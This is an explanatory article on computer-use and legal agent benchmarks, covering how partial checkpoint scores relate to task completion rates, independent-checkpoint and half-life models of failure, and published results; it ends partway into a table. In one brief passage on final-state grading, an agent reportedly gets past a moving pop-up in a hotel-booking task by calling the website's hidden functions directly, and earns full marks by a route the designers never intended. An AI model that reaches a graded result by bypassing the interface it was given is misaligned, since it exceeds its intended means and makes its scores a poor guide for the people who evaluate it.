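# Why checkpoint pass rates diverge from end-to-end task completion in long-horizon computer-use agents

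## How long computer tasks are set and scored

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer. It reads screenshots, moves the mouse, types and opens files, and it often also runs commands or short programs. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of short tasks, typically a few dozen actions long. Newer ones contain long-horizon tasks, which need many connected steps and typically take a skilled person an hour or more.

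A long task has many requirements, and a single pass-or-fail grade doesn't show when an agent has met most of them but missed a few. Some benchmark designers therefore split each task into checkpoints, which are requirements graded separately as pass or fail. An agent's partial score is roughly the share of checkpoints it passes, and its completion rate is the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. An agent can pass most of the checkpoints in a benchmark and still complete few of the tasks.

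### What an agent does at each step

The language model in a computer-use agent controls the computer through a separate program. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of 17 tools, which include taking a screenshot, clicking at a given point, typing text and zooming in on part of the screen. It responds with a tool call, which is a request for one action with the details filled in, such as a left click at a particular pair of coordinates. The program performs the action and sends back the result, and the model then chooses its next request. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model stops requesting actions and replies to the user in text.

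A step is one turn of that loop. In the simplest setting, each step contains one tool call. Some settings let models batch several calls into one step, such as clicking a search box, typing some words and taking a new screenshot. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, averaged about 190 steps per task on the benchmark OSWorld 2.0 when it could make only one call per step. With batching, it averaged about 482 calls in 103 steps, or nearly five calls per step. The benchmark's usual limit of 500 steps therefore allows very different amounts of activity depending on whether the model can batch calls.

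Anthropic tells developers to run the calls in a batch one after another and to stop at the first that fails, because typed text goes wherever the preceding click put the cursor. But a click on the wrong button doesn't count as a failure, since the program performed the click as requested and reports success. The agent finds out only if it notices in a later screenshot that the screen looks wrong.

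### An expense claim from instruction to submission

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. The benchmark contains 108 tasks drawn from everyday and professional computer work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, reports a median time of roughly 1.6 hours per task for a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

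One task is an expense claim for a user who attended NeurIPS 2025, an AI research conference, and gave a talk at Stanford. The claim covers the registration fee, flights and hotels. According to the instruction, the receipts should be in the email inbox, the charges can be confirmed in the bank account, and more material is on the desktop. The employer's reimbursement policy is already open in a word processor, and the agent has to follow it step by step. The user refers the agent to an earlier expense report for personal details.

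In one recorded run, the agent took 493 steps on this task, just within the budget. It started with the policy and by step 9 had scrolled to the account codes, 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for subsistence. The claim form requires these codes, and the agent could not have guessed them. At step 10 it moved to the inbox, where it found messages from the conference, Stanford, an airline and the rental site Airbnb. The receipts are real and cluttered. The Airbnb receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 in service fees, $247.38 in taxes and a total of $2,353.99, and the agent has to pick the right figure.

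At step 139 the agent opened the earlier expense report and found the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else on the machine. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions to show only travel and compared two flights and two rentals with the receipts. At step 274 it ran a short program that assembled the evidence into three documents. By step 290 it was filling in the header of the new claim. It then entered five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver, and submitted the claim at step 492.

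That outline leaves out two complications. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's lead authors, describes an email notification that interrupts the agent midway because a number has changed. The agent has to notice the change and revise its plan, including anything it has already entered using the old figure. Snorkel AI is a data company that supported the benchmark. The other complication is that the evidence for the claim may be incomplete or inconsistent, in which case the agent should ask the user before submitting. A second language model plays the user and answers. Agents on the original OSWorld were told not to ask and to do their best with what they had.

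A clearer example of when to ask is the same benchmark's visa application task, in which the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. Nothing on the computer can make up the difference, so the agent has to stop before the final signature and request a certificate showing enough money.

The recorded expense run ended with a submitted claim and a report number, but the agent made mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. The run received a partial score of 0.76 out of 1 and counts as a failure in the completion rate.

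### From a task to a list of checkpoints

For each task, the designers wrote an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which are conditions the computer should satisfy once the agent has stopped. For an expense claim, these might be that the form has the right cost centre, the airfare line has code 10120, and the attached document contains the airline ticket. Before accepting a task, the team had another agent attempt it, and a person then checked the result to confirm that the task and its scoring were correct.

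According to Snorkel AI's account, Yuan said the team weighted each checkpoint by its importance and difficulty. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, much less than getting the piece of information the whole task depends on.

OSWorld 2.0 grades only the end result, a method known as final-state grading. To make this practical, it runs its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and an expense system, because live websites change their layouts, block automated visitors and don't give a grader access to their databases. Each copy keeps its contents in a structured record, and the designers load a starting record before the run. When the agent stops, a grading program reads the final record and any files the agent uploaded, then tests each condition. Most of the tests are ordinary code. A language model judges the rest, which carry about 11.5% of the total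 score.

Final-state grading is attractive because it lets agents choose their own method. An agent can build the three attachments by hand in a word processor or generate them with a program, as the recorded run did, and the grader inspects the same three documents either way. This matters because agents work in very different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and direct file changes in 71% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14% and more often mixed code with clicking.

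The scoring doesn't require an agent to pass checkpoints in order. A listener at Yuan's talk asked whether a later checkpoint could count only if an earlier one was correct. Yuan replied that the benchmark grades every checkpoint separately because it uses only the final state of the machine. Some checkpoints do follow a sequence in practice, since an agent can't finish a calculation without first collecting the numbers, but an agent that gets the beginning wrong and the end right still earns the later credit. The outcomes can still be related, because one misread receipt can make an agent fail several checkpoints.

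Dong (2026) argues in *OSWorld-Pro* that grading only the final state gives little insight into how and why an agent failed. For example, a blank field could result from a typing error or a misplaced click, which need different fixes. *OSWorld-Pro* instead divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and uses language models to judge how far the agent got through them. Many of the subgoals depend on earlier ones. Final-state grading can also reward a route that the designers never intended. In a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 struggled with a moving pop-up, searched the website's code, called its hidden functions directly and received full marks.

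The original OSWorld scored each task as a pass or a fail, which works tolerably for a task of 30 actions. Yuan stopped using this as the only measure because an agent that fails a task of several hundred steps may still have done part of it, and the team wanted to know how much. Under pass/fail scoring, the expense run with a partial score of 0.76 and a run that never opened the inbox would both get zero. The designers kept pass/fail as the primary measure and added the partial score as a second measure.

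### Steps are not checkpoints

Checkpoints assess what the agent has left behind, so they don't correspond to a fixed number of steps. The averages of 318 tool calls and 27 checkpoints work out to about twelve calls per checkpoint, but this doesn't mean that an agent passes a checkpoint every twelve calls.

Many steps produce nothing that a grader checks. Among the agents studied for the benchmark, about 14% of all actions were waits, and a large part of the rest went into reading the screen and working out how a program behaves. A single checkpoint can also depend on steps spread across the whole run. To fill in one airfare line, the agent needs a code from the policy (step 9), an amount from an airline email, and a matching charge from the bank (step 249), and it types the result sometime after step 290. If the grader checks the amount on that line, the result depends on dozens of actions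 in four applications.

Conversely, one step can settle many checkpoints. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must black out every spider in a 19-second video game clip. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one command that placed 14 black boxes at chosen times and positions. The grader sampled different moments of the finished video. At about 8.5 seconds, the spider was on the left and the box was on the right, so the agent failed that checkpoint. It lost further credit elsewhere because some boxes were so large that they hid the background. The run scored 0.69. If the agent had misread the timing of the clip, the same command would have misplaced most of the boxes.

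The same thing can happen in the expense claim. Suppose the agent misreads the table of account codes by one row at step 9, then copies the error into five expense lines. If each line's code is a checkpoint, the grader records five failures for one mistake, so the number of failed checkpoints is a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

### The partial score and the completion rate

Both scores follow from the same table of passes and fails. Let $N$ be the number of tasks. For checkpoint $j$ of task $i$, let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and let $w_{ij}$ be its weight, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. The score on a single task is the total weight of the checkpoints that pass:

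$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

The partial score $P$ is the average of these task scores, and the completion rate $C$ is the share of tasks with no failed checkpoint:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_j x_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 if every $x_{ij}$ in the task is 1, and a single failure makes it 0. Epoch AI calls the completion rate "binary accuracy", and it appears in other benchmarks as the strict, all-pass or resolved rate.

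Take three invented tasks with five checkpoints each, all of equal weight, so that each checkpoint is worth 0.2.

| Task | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 | Task score | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a trip | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.0 | yes |
| File a claim | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.8 | no |
| Edit a video | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.6 | no |

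The agent passed twelve of fifteen checkpoints and finished one of three tasks. Its partial score is the average of its three task scores, (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8, or 80%. Its completion rate is 1/3, or about 33%.

Weighting the checkpoints changes the partial score but not the completion rate. Suppose the failed check in the expense claim matters most and has a weight of 0.4, while the other four have 0.15 each. The score on that task drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and the partial score drops to about 73%. The completion rate is still 33%, because a task with any failed check is incomplete, whatever the check's weight. The partial score is averaged over tasks rather than over all checkpoints pooled together, so a task with ten checkpoints counts as much as one with forty.

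When OSWorld 2.0 was released, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, using its highest reasoning setting and batched tool calls. Its partial score was 54.8%, meaning that it satisfied more than half of the requirements by weight on the average task. Its completion rate was 20.6%, meaning that it satisfied all the requirements on about 22 of the 108 tasks. Later models have raised both numbers, but the gap between them has not clearly narrowed. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and 41.7%, on a run with modified tasks and grading.

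## What a partial score says about completion

Because a completed task always scores 1, we can calculate how far apart the partial score $P$ and the completion rate $C$ can be, whether checkpoints fail separately or together.

The limits below are exact only if both scores cover the same tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring unfamiliar software, counts an OSWorld 2.0 task that failed during setup as zero in both averages, so both cover all 82 tasks.

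### The highest and lowest possible completion rates

A finished task adds 1 to the total behind the partial score, and an unfinished task adds zero or more. The partial score is therefore at least as high as the completion rate:

$$C \le P$$

An agent with a partial score of 54.8% cannot have completed more than 54.8% of its tasks. Its completion rate equals its partial score only if it scores zero on every task it doesn't finish.

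The lower limit depends on how little credit an agent can lose and still fail a task. An unfinished task has at least one failed checkpoint, so it loses at least the weight of its lightest checkpoint. Let $w$ be the smallest checkpoint weight anywhere in the benchmark. No unfinished task can score above $1-w$, which gives

$$P \le C + (1-C)(1-w) = 1 - w(1-C)$$

and, after rearranging,

$$C \ge 1 - \frac{1-P}{w}$$

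Here $1-P$ is the average credit lost per task. Each unfinished task loses at least $w$, so the share of tasks that are unfinished is at most $(1-P)/w$. If this bound is 1 or more, the formula doesn't guarantee that any task was finished.

OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task. Suppose they all have equal weight and an agent passes 26 of the 27 on every task. Its partial score is 96.3%, but it has completed no tasks. Any partial score up to 96.3% is compatible with a completion rate of zero. Above that level, the minimum possible completion rate rises by 27 percentage points for each additional percentage point of partial score.

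The table gives the lowest possible completion rate for tasks with different numbers of equal checkpoints.

| Checkpoints per task | Partial score 80% | 95% | 98% | 99% | Highest partial score with no task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| 27 | 0% | 0% | 46% | 73% | 96.3% |
| 55 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 98.2% |

With one checkpoint per task, the partial score equals the completion rate. The more checkpoints a task is split into, the less a high partial score guarantees about completion.

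The lower limit on the completion rate is highest when all checkpoints have equal weight. The weights in a task add up to 1, so the lightest of 27 checkpoints can't weigh more than 1/27, and it weighs less if some checkpoints count more than others. If entering a name correctly were worth 1% of every task, an agent that got only the name wrong each time would have a partial score of 99% and a completion rate of zero.

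Published partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are well below 96.3%, so on their own they set an upper limit on the completion rate but no lower limit above zero. In results from XLANG Lab, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 with batched tool calls (49.5% versus 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% versus 18.2%). Predicting a completion rate from a partial score requires a further assumption about how failures are spread across tasks. A common one is that checkpoints are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

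### The average score on unfinished tasks

More follows when a benchmark publishes both scores. Finished tasks all score 1. If unfinished tasks have an average score of $U$, then

$$P = C + (1-C)\,U \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = \frac{P-C}{1-C}$$

Claude Opus 4.8's average score on unfinished tasks is (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206) = 0.342 / 0.794, or about 43%. With 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an unfinished task with that score would have about 12 passes and 15 failures.

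The average unfinished task earned only 43% of its credit, so XLANG Lab's description of the strict completion threshold as the hard "last mile" fits only some runs, such as the expense claim that scored 0.76. That average also limits how many near misses there can have been. At most 48% of the unfinished tasks (0.43/0.9) can have scored 0.9 or more, and even that would require every other unfinished task to score zero.

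The same formula works for any published pair of scores. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports the results in the table for Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters.

| Model on OSWorld 2.0 | Partial score | Completion rate | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched calls | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
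| Claude Opus 4.7, batched calls | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 but had a higher partial score because it did better on the tasks it left unfinished.

The average can be far from the score of a typical unfinished task. MiniMax M3 averaged 19% on unfinished tasks, but according to XLANG Lab, it scored zero on 45% of all tasks and earned partial credit on another 50%. Its average on the partial-credit tasks was (22.3 − 4.6) / 50, or about 35%.

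The gap between the two scores is also hard to interpret by itself. Rearranging the formula gives $P - C = (1-C)\,U$, so the gap is the share of tasks left unfinished multiplied by the average score on them. Opus 4.8 has a gap of 34 percentage points because it left 79% of tasks unfinished, with an average score of 43% on them. Claude Fable 5.1, in a later result, has a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7%. Its gap is 36 points, from 58% of tasks unfinished at an average of 62%. Fable 5.1 has a slightly wider gap even though it finished twice as large a share of the tasks and got further on the rest. The changes to tasks and grading in its run may account for some of the improvement.

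### How an agent can pass 96% of the criteria and finish 27% of the tasks

The gap can also be large when the average unfinished task has a nearly perfect score. The clearest example is the Legal Agent Benchmark, which Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, released in May 2026. Its agents work through file tools and typed commands rather than a screen and mouse, so it isn't a computer-use test, but its scoring has the same structure.

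*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 public tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Each task has a short instruction, written as a senior lawyer would brief a junior one, and a folder of documents about the client's case. The agent has to find the relevant material and produce a finished document. The public tasks have more than 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 60 each.

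One task concerns the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. Some of that company's contracts contain clauses that take effect if it changes owner, and the agent has to find them, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo. The folder contains eight important contracts and other material that may not matter. The 57 criteria cover nine legal issues planted in the documents, with four to nine criteria each. One requires the memo to say that an exclusive licence would become non-exclusive after the sale. Others cover the severity rating, the money at stake or the recommended action. Harvey counts the task as complete only if the memo passes all 57, the standard it expects a reviewing lawyer to apply.

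Harvey also keeps a private set of 120 tasks for testing. The leaderboard *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), from the model evaluation company Vals AI, gives results on that set as of 19 November 2026. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, ranked first, passing 96.3% of the criteria and completing 27.1% of the tasks. Two language models grade each submission separately and Vals AI averages their results, so the 27.1% is equivalent to 65 passes out of 240 verdicts, or 32.5 tasks.

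The private tasks have slightly fewer criteria than the public ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a range of 44 to 90 per task, with a median of 55. According to the same document, Harvey's scoring pools the criteria from all the tasks, so a task with 90 criteria counts about twice as much as one with 44. The criteria pass rate therefore differs slightly from the partial score, which weights every task equally.

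Pooling makes it possible to count the failures directly. If the average task has about 55 criteria, the 120 tasks have about 6,600. Argon failed 3.7% of them, which is about 244 failures, or two per task. The completion rate depends on how many different tasks those failures fall in:

- If every task had at least one failure, Argon would have finished none of them. That takes only 120 failures, about half the actual number.
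- If the failures were packed into as few tasks as possible, they would fill about five, and Argon would have finished the other 115, or 96%.
- In fact they fell in 87 or 88 tasks, about 73% of the set.

The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of 6,600 criteria and the other is a share of 120 tasks. One failed criterion lowers the criteria pass rate by about 0.015 percentage points, but if it is the only failure in its task, it also lowers the completion rate by 0.83 points.

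The 87 or 88 unfinished tasks had 244 failed criteria between them, or nearly three each. The average unfinished document therefore passed about 52 of 55 criteria, or 95%. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it didn't finish. Argon's low completion rate comes mostly from documents that were almost right, while much of the lost credit on OSWorld 2.0 comes from tasks that were far from done.

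A small difference in the criteria pass rate can also accompany a large difference in completion. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 94.6% of the criteria and completed 16.3% of the tasks. It trailed Argon by 1.7 points on criteria and by nearly 11 points on completion. With 55 criteria per task, a gap of 1.7 points is about one extra failed criterion per task.

Models can also rank differently by criteria passed than by tasks completed. Muse Ember passed 95.5% of the criteria and completed 25.0% of the tasks, while Qwen 4 Max passed 95.7% and completed 21.3%. Muse Ember failed slightly more criteria, but those failures were in fewer tasks.

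Earlier models passed most of the criteria and completed even fewer tasks. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested that May, completed 7.1% of the private tasks. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers a separate test of 28 models in July. The leader, Claude Fable 5, passed 93.6% of the criteria and completed 14.2% of the tasks. Most of the 28 models passed more than half of the criteria, but 13 completed no tasks.

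The formula for unfinished tasks doesn't hold when completion requires something the criteria don't measure. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a later version of that test, also checks each document for statements that the client's files contradict or don't support. One serious false statement makes the task incomplete, even if the document passes every criterion. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, passed 96.0% of the criteria but completed only 8.9% of the tasks, and its documents contained an average of 1.68 serious false statements. The formula gives an average of about 96% on its unfinished tasks, but that figure would be wrong if any of those tasks passed every criterion and failed only because of a false statement.

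## The independent-checkpoint model

A common explanation for low completion rates is that small chances of failure accumulate over a long task. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95% of the time will probably pass any particular one, but a task with 27 checkpoints gives it 27 chances to fail. The independent-checkpoint model turns this explanation into a formula for predicting completion. It has four premises:

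- A task is complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint.
- Every checkpoint has the same probability $p$ of passing.
- The outcomes are independent, so passing or failing one checkpoint doesn't change the chance of passing another.
- The agent never repairs a mistake.

Under these premises, the chance of passing two checkpoints is $p \times p$, and the chance of passing all $n$ checkpoints in a task is

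$$C = p^n$$

The table shows the completion rates this gives.

| Pass rate per checkpoint | 5 checkpoints | 27 checkpoints | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 5.8% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 76% | 37% |
| 99.6% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

An agent that passes 95% of checkpoints finishes about three quarters of tasks with five checkpoints but only a quarter of tasks with 27. To finish 90% of the tasks with 27 checkpoints, it has to pass 99.6% of checkpoints.

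We can also turn the formula around and ask how long a task can be if the agent is to finish it with probability $s$. Setting $s = p^n$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that passes each checkpoint 99% of the time can finish tasks of up to 68 checkpoints at least half the time. At 99.6%, the limit is 172 checkpoints. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, these limits drop to 22 and 55. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the failure rate per checkpoint roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula for steps and use it to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.6% looks negligible on a single step, but it lets the agent finish tasks about two and a half times as long.

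Sinha and colleagues present the constant $p$ as a simplification, and their own experiments contradict it. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the models' accuracy started near 100% and fell as the task went on.

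Whether agents repair mistakes matters less with final-state grading. If an agent enters the wrong account code and corrects it before stopping, the checkpoint passes, so the measured pass rate already includes the repair. Repairs matter more when $p$ describes a single step and the formula treats one bad step as the end of the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for repairs in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, a problem was flagged but never fixed. This evidence is limited because a language model annotated the runs and because the sample excluded successful runs, where successful repairs are more likely to be found.

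### Averaging before multiplying

Checkpoints are not equally hard, and tasks don't all have the same number of them. The model can handle both if it keeps the assumption of independence. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that the agent passes checkpoint $j$ of task $i$. The expected completion rate is then

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_j p_{ij}$$

The independent-checkpoint model multiplies the pass rates within each task and then averages the products over the tasks. Averaging the pass rates first and raising the result to the power $n$ gives a different answer.

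Suppose a task has 26 checkpoints that the agent passes 99% of the time and one that it passes 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 97.2%, which gives an estimated completion rate of $0.972^{27}$, or about 46%. Multiplying the individual pass rates gives the correct figure, $0.99^{26} \times 0.5$, or 38.5%. Averaging within a task overestimates completion because numbers with a given average have their largest product when they are all equal.

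Averaging checkpoint pass rates across tasks of different difficulty makes the model underestimate end-to-end completion. Suppose every task has 27 checkpoints, and an agent passes 99% of them on half of the tasks and 61% on the other half. Its average pass rate is 80%, so the model predicts a completion rate of $0.8^{27}$, or 0.24%. The agent finishes 76% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, so its overall completion rate is 38%, about 160 times the prediction.

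When tasks vary in length, a completion rate predicted from the average length is also too low. If half of the tasks have 5 checkpoints and half have 49, the average is 27. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95% of the time would finish 25% of tasks if they all had 27 checkpoints. With the mix of lengths, it would finish 77% of the short tasks and 8% of the long ones, or 43% overall.

A published partial score averages over both checkpoints and tasks, so a prediction based on it contains errors in both directions. The examples suggest that the error from averaging over tasks can be much larger than the error from averaging over checkpoints.

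### Ord's half-life

The number of checkpoints in a task is partly the designer's choice. A designer could split an expense claim into ten requirements or fifty, and $p$ would have to change accordingly. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by measuring a task by the time a person needs for it. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, so the predicted chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether we treat it as one task or as six tasks of ten minutes.

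A constant failure rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay. If an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person time $T$, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Ord calls $T$ the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The half-life model is closely related to the checkpoint formula. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a median of 1.6 hours and have about 27 checkpoints each, or roughly one for every three and a half minutes of work. An agent with a half-life of 1.6 hours would pass each checkpoint about 97.5% of the time.

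The data came from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and related their success to how long the tasks took humans. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. This is the half-life in Ord's model.

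The time horizon for any other success rate $s$ is $\ln s / \ln 0.5$ times the half-life. That is about 0.32 of the half-life for 80% success, 1/69 for 99%, and 1/693 for 99.9%. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the estimate's margin of error. It also predicts that the agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

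Ord fitted decay curves to METR's results for six agents. These curves matched some agents' results better than METR's own curves and others worse. Overall they fitted about as well, with one adjustable parameter per agent instead of two. Ord called this suggestive and did not run a formal statistical comparison.

People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those lasting twelve hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate at twelve hours, or eight half-lives, would be 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. METR's human curve might also combine people of different abilities, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant failure rate.

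### Is the failure rate constant?

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines last before they fail. It adds a shape parameter $\kappa$ to the decay curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every AI model in METR's data, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. The human value was about 0.37.

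This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. Compared with the half-life model, a falling rate implies more success on tasks much longer than the 50% horizon and less on much shorter tasks.

The Weibull curve doesn't clearly fit the data better than METR's, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models. METR (2026) compared these and several other curves by leaving out a group of related tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the omitted results. The Weibull and most versions of METR's curve had similar errors. The best predictions came from a version of METR's curve in which all agents share the same slope.

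A good fit also doesn't show that success depends on a series of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation without steps. It treats each attempt as a game between the agent and the task, with longer tasks as stronger opponents, and predicts the result from the difference between their ratings, as in chess. In the simplest form, an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is very close to METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

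These curves can all agree at 50% and still differ greatly at high reliability. The table shows each curve's prediction for an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

| Curve | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 min | 51 s |
| Task length as a difficulty rating | 15 min | 36 s |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.8$ | 14 min | 18 s |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 9 min | 3 s |

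Existing data are insufficient to determine which value in the last column is correct. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Grading errors would have to affect far fewer than 1% of the tasks, because otherwise even an agent that solved every correctly graded task would appear to fall short of 99%.

A more basic problem with inferring a falling failure rate from these curves is that METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences in difficulty alone can produce the observed shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half, at every task length. It will finish about 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched this result would predict 20% of two-hour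 tasks, but the agent will finish 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall with time even though it is constant on every individual task. When Zhao simulated data with a constant rate within each task and varied difficulty between tasks, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53. Ord had mentioned the same possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task and its failure rate is constant, two attempts will both succeed 49% of the time. A single attempt at a task twice as long, and equally hard per minute, also has a 49% chance of success. The two probabilities remain equal for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If both attempts succeed more often than a single attempt at double the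 length, the failure rate is rising within tasks.

Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate. In the older release, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer one, nine of ten models did, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. It is therefore still unclear whether the rate changes and, if so, in which direction.

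Even this test assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a simple version of that assumption using chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 24-step chains and 48-step chains that began with the same 24 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chain but only 573 of 800 at the long one, mostly because the long chain's instructions contained longer lists of numbers. In a similar test with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. These models were not operating computers, but the results undermine the general assumption that $p$ is constant. If the same step is harder inside a longer task, we can't measure $p$ on short tasks and raise it to a higher power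 for long ones.

There is less evidence for computer use. METR's tasks were mostly software and research work, and METR reported in a note on limitations that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. On OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models it compared completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Completion falls with task length under all the curves, so these results don't favour a constant failure rate over the alternatives.

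### Using a published pass rate as p

The simplest test of the independent-checkpoint model is to put a benchmark's partial score into the formula and compare the predicted completion rate with the actual one. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 54.8%, so the formula gives a completion rate of $0.548^{27}$, or roughly one task in ten million, whereas Opus 4.8 actually completed 20.6% of tasks.

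The calculation is approximate because checkpoints differ in weight and tasks differ in length, but these differences can't explain an error this large. Even if every task had only five checkpoints, a pass rate of 54.8% would give a completion rate of 5%. For the model to give 20.6%, the average task would need fewer than three independent checkpoints.

The prediction for the Legal Agent Benchmark is closer but still too low. Gemini 4 Argon passed 96.3% of criteria and completed 27.1% of tasks. With the private tasks' median of 55 criteria, the formula predicts 12.6% completion, or about 10% with the average of 60 in the public set described by Grupen and colleagues. Differences in task length don't explain the gap either. Even if every private task were as short as the shortest, which have 44 criteria, the prediction would be only 19%.

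The formula also underpredicts completion for other models. Vals AI gives both scores for eight models on the legal tasks, and each completed at least twice the predicted share. The errors are larger in a separate test by Artificial Analysis, where models passed fewer of the criteria. The last column of the table below gives the pass rate at which the formula would produce the observed completion rate.

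| Model and test | Published pass rate | Predicted completion | Observed completion | Pass rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
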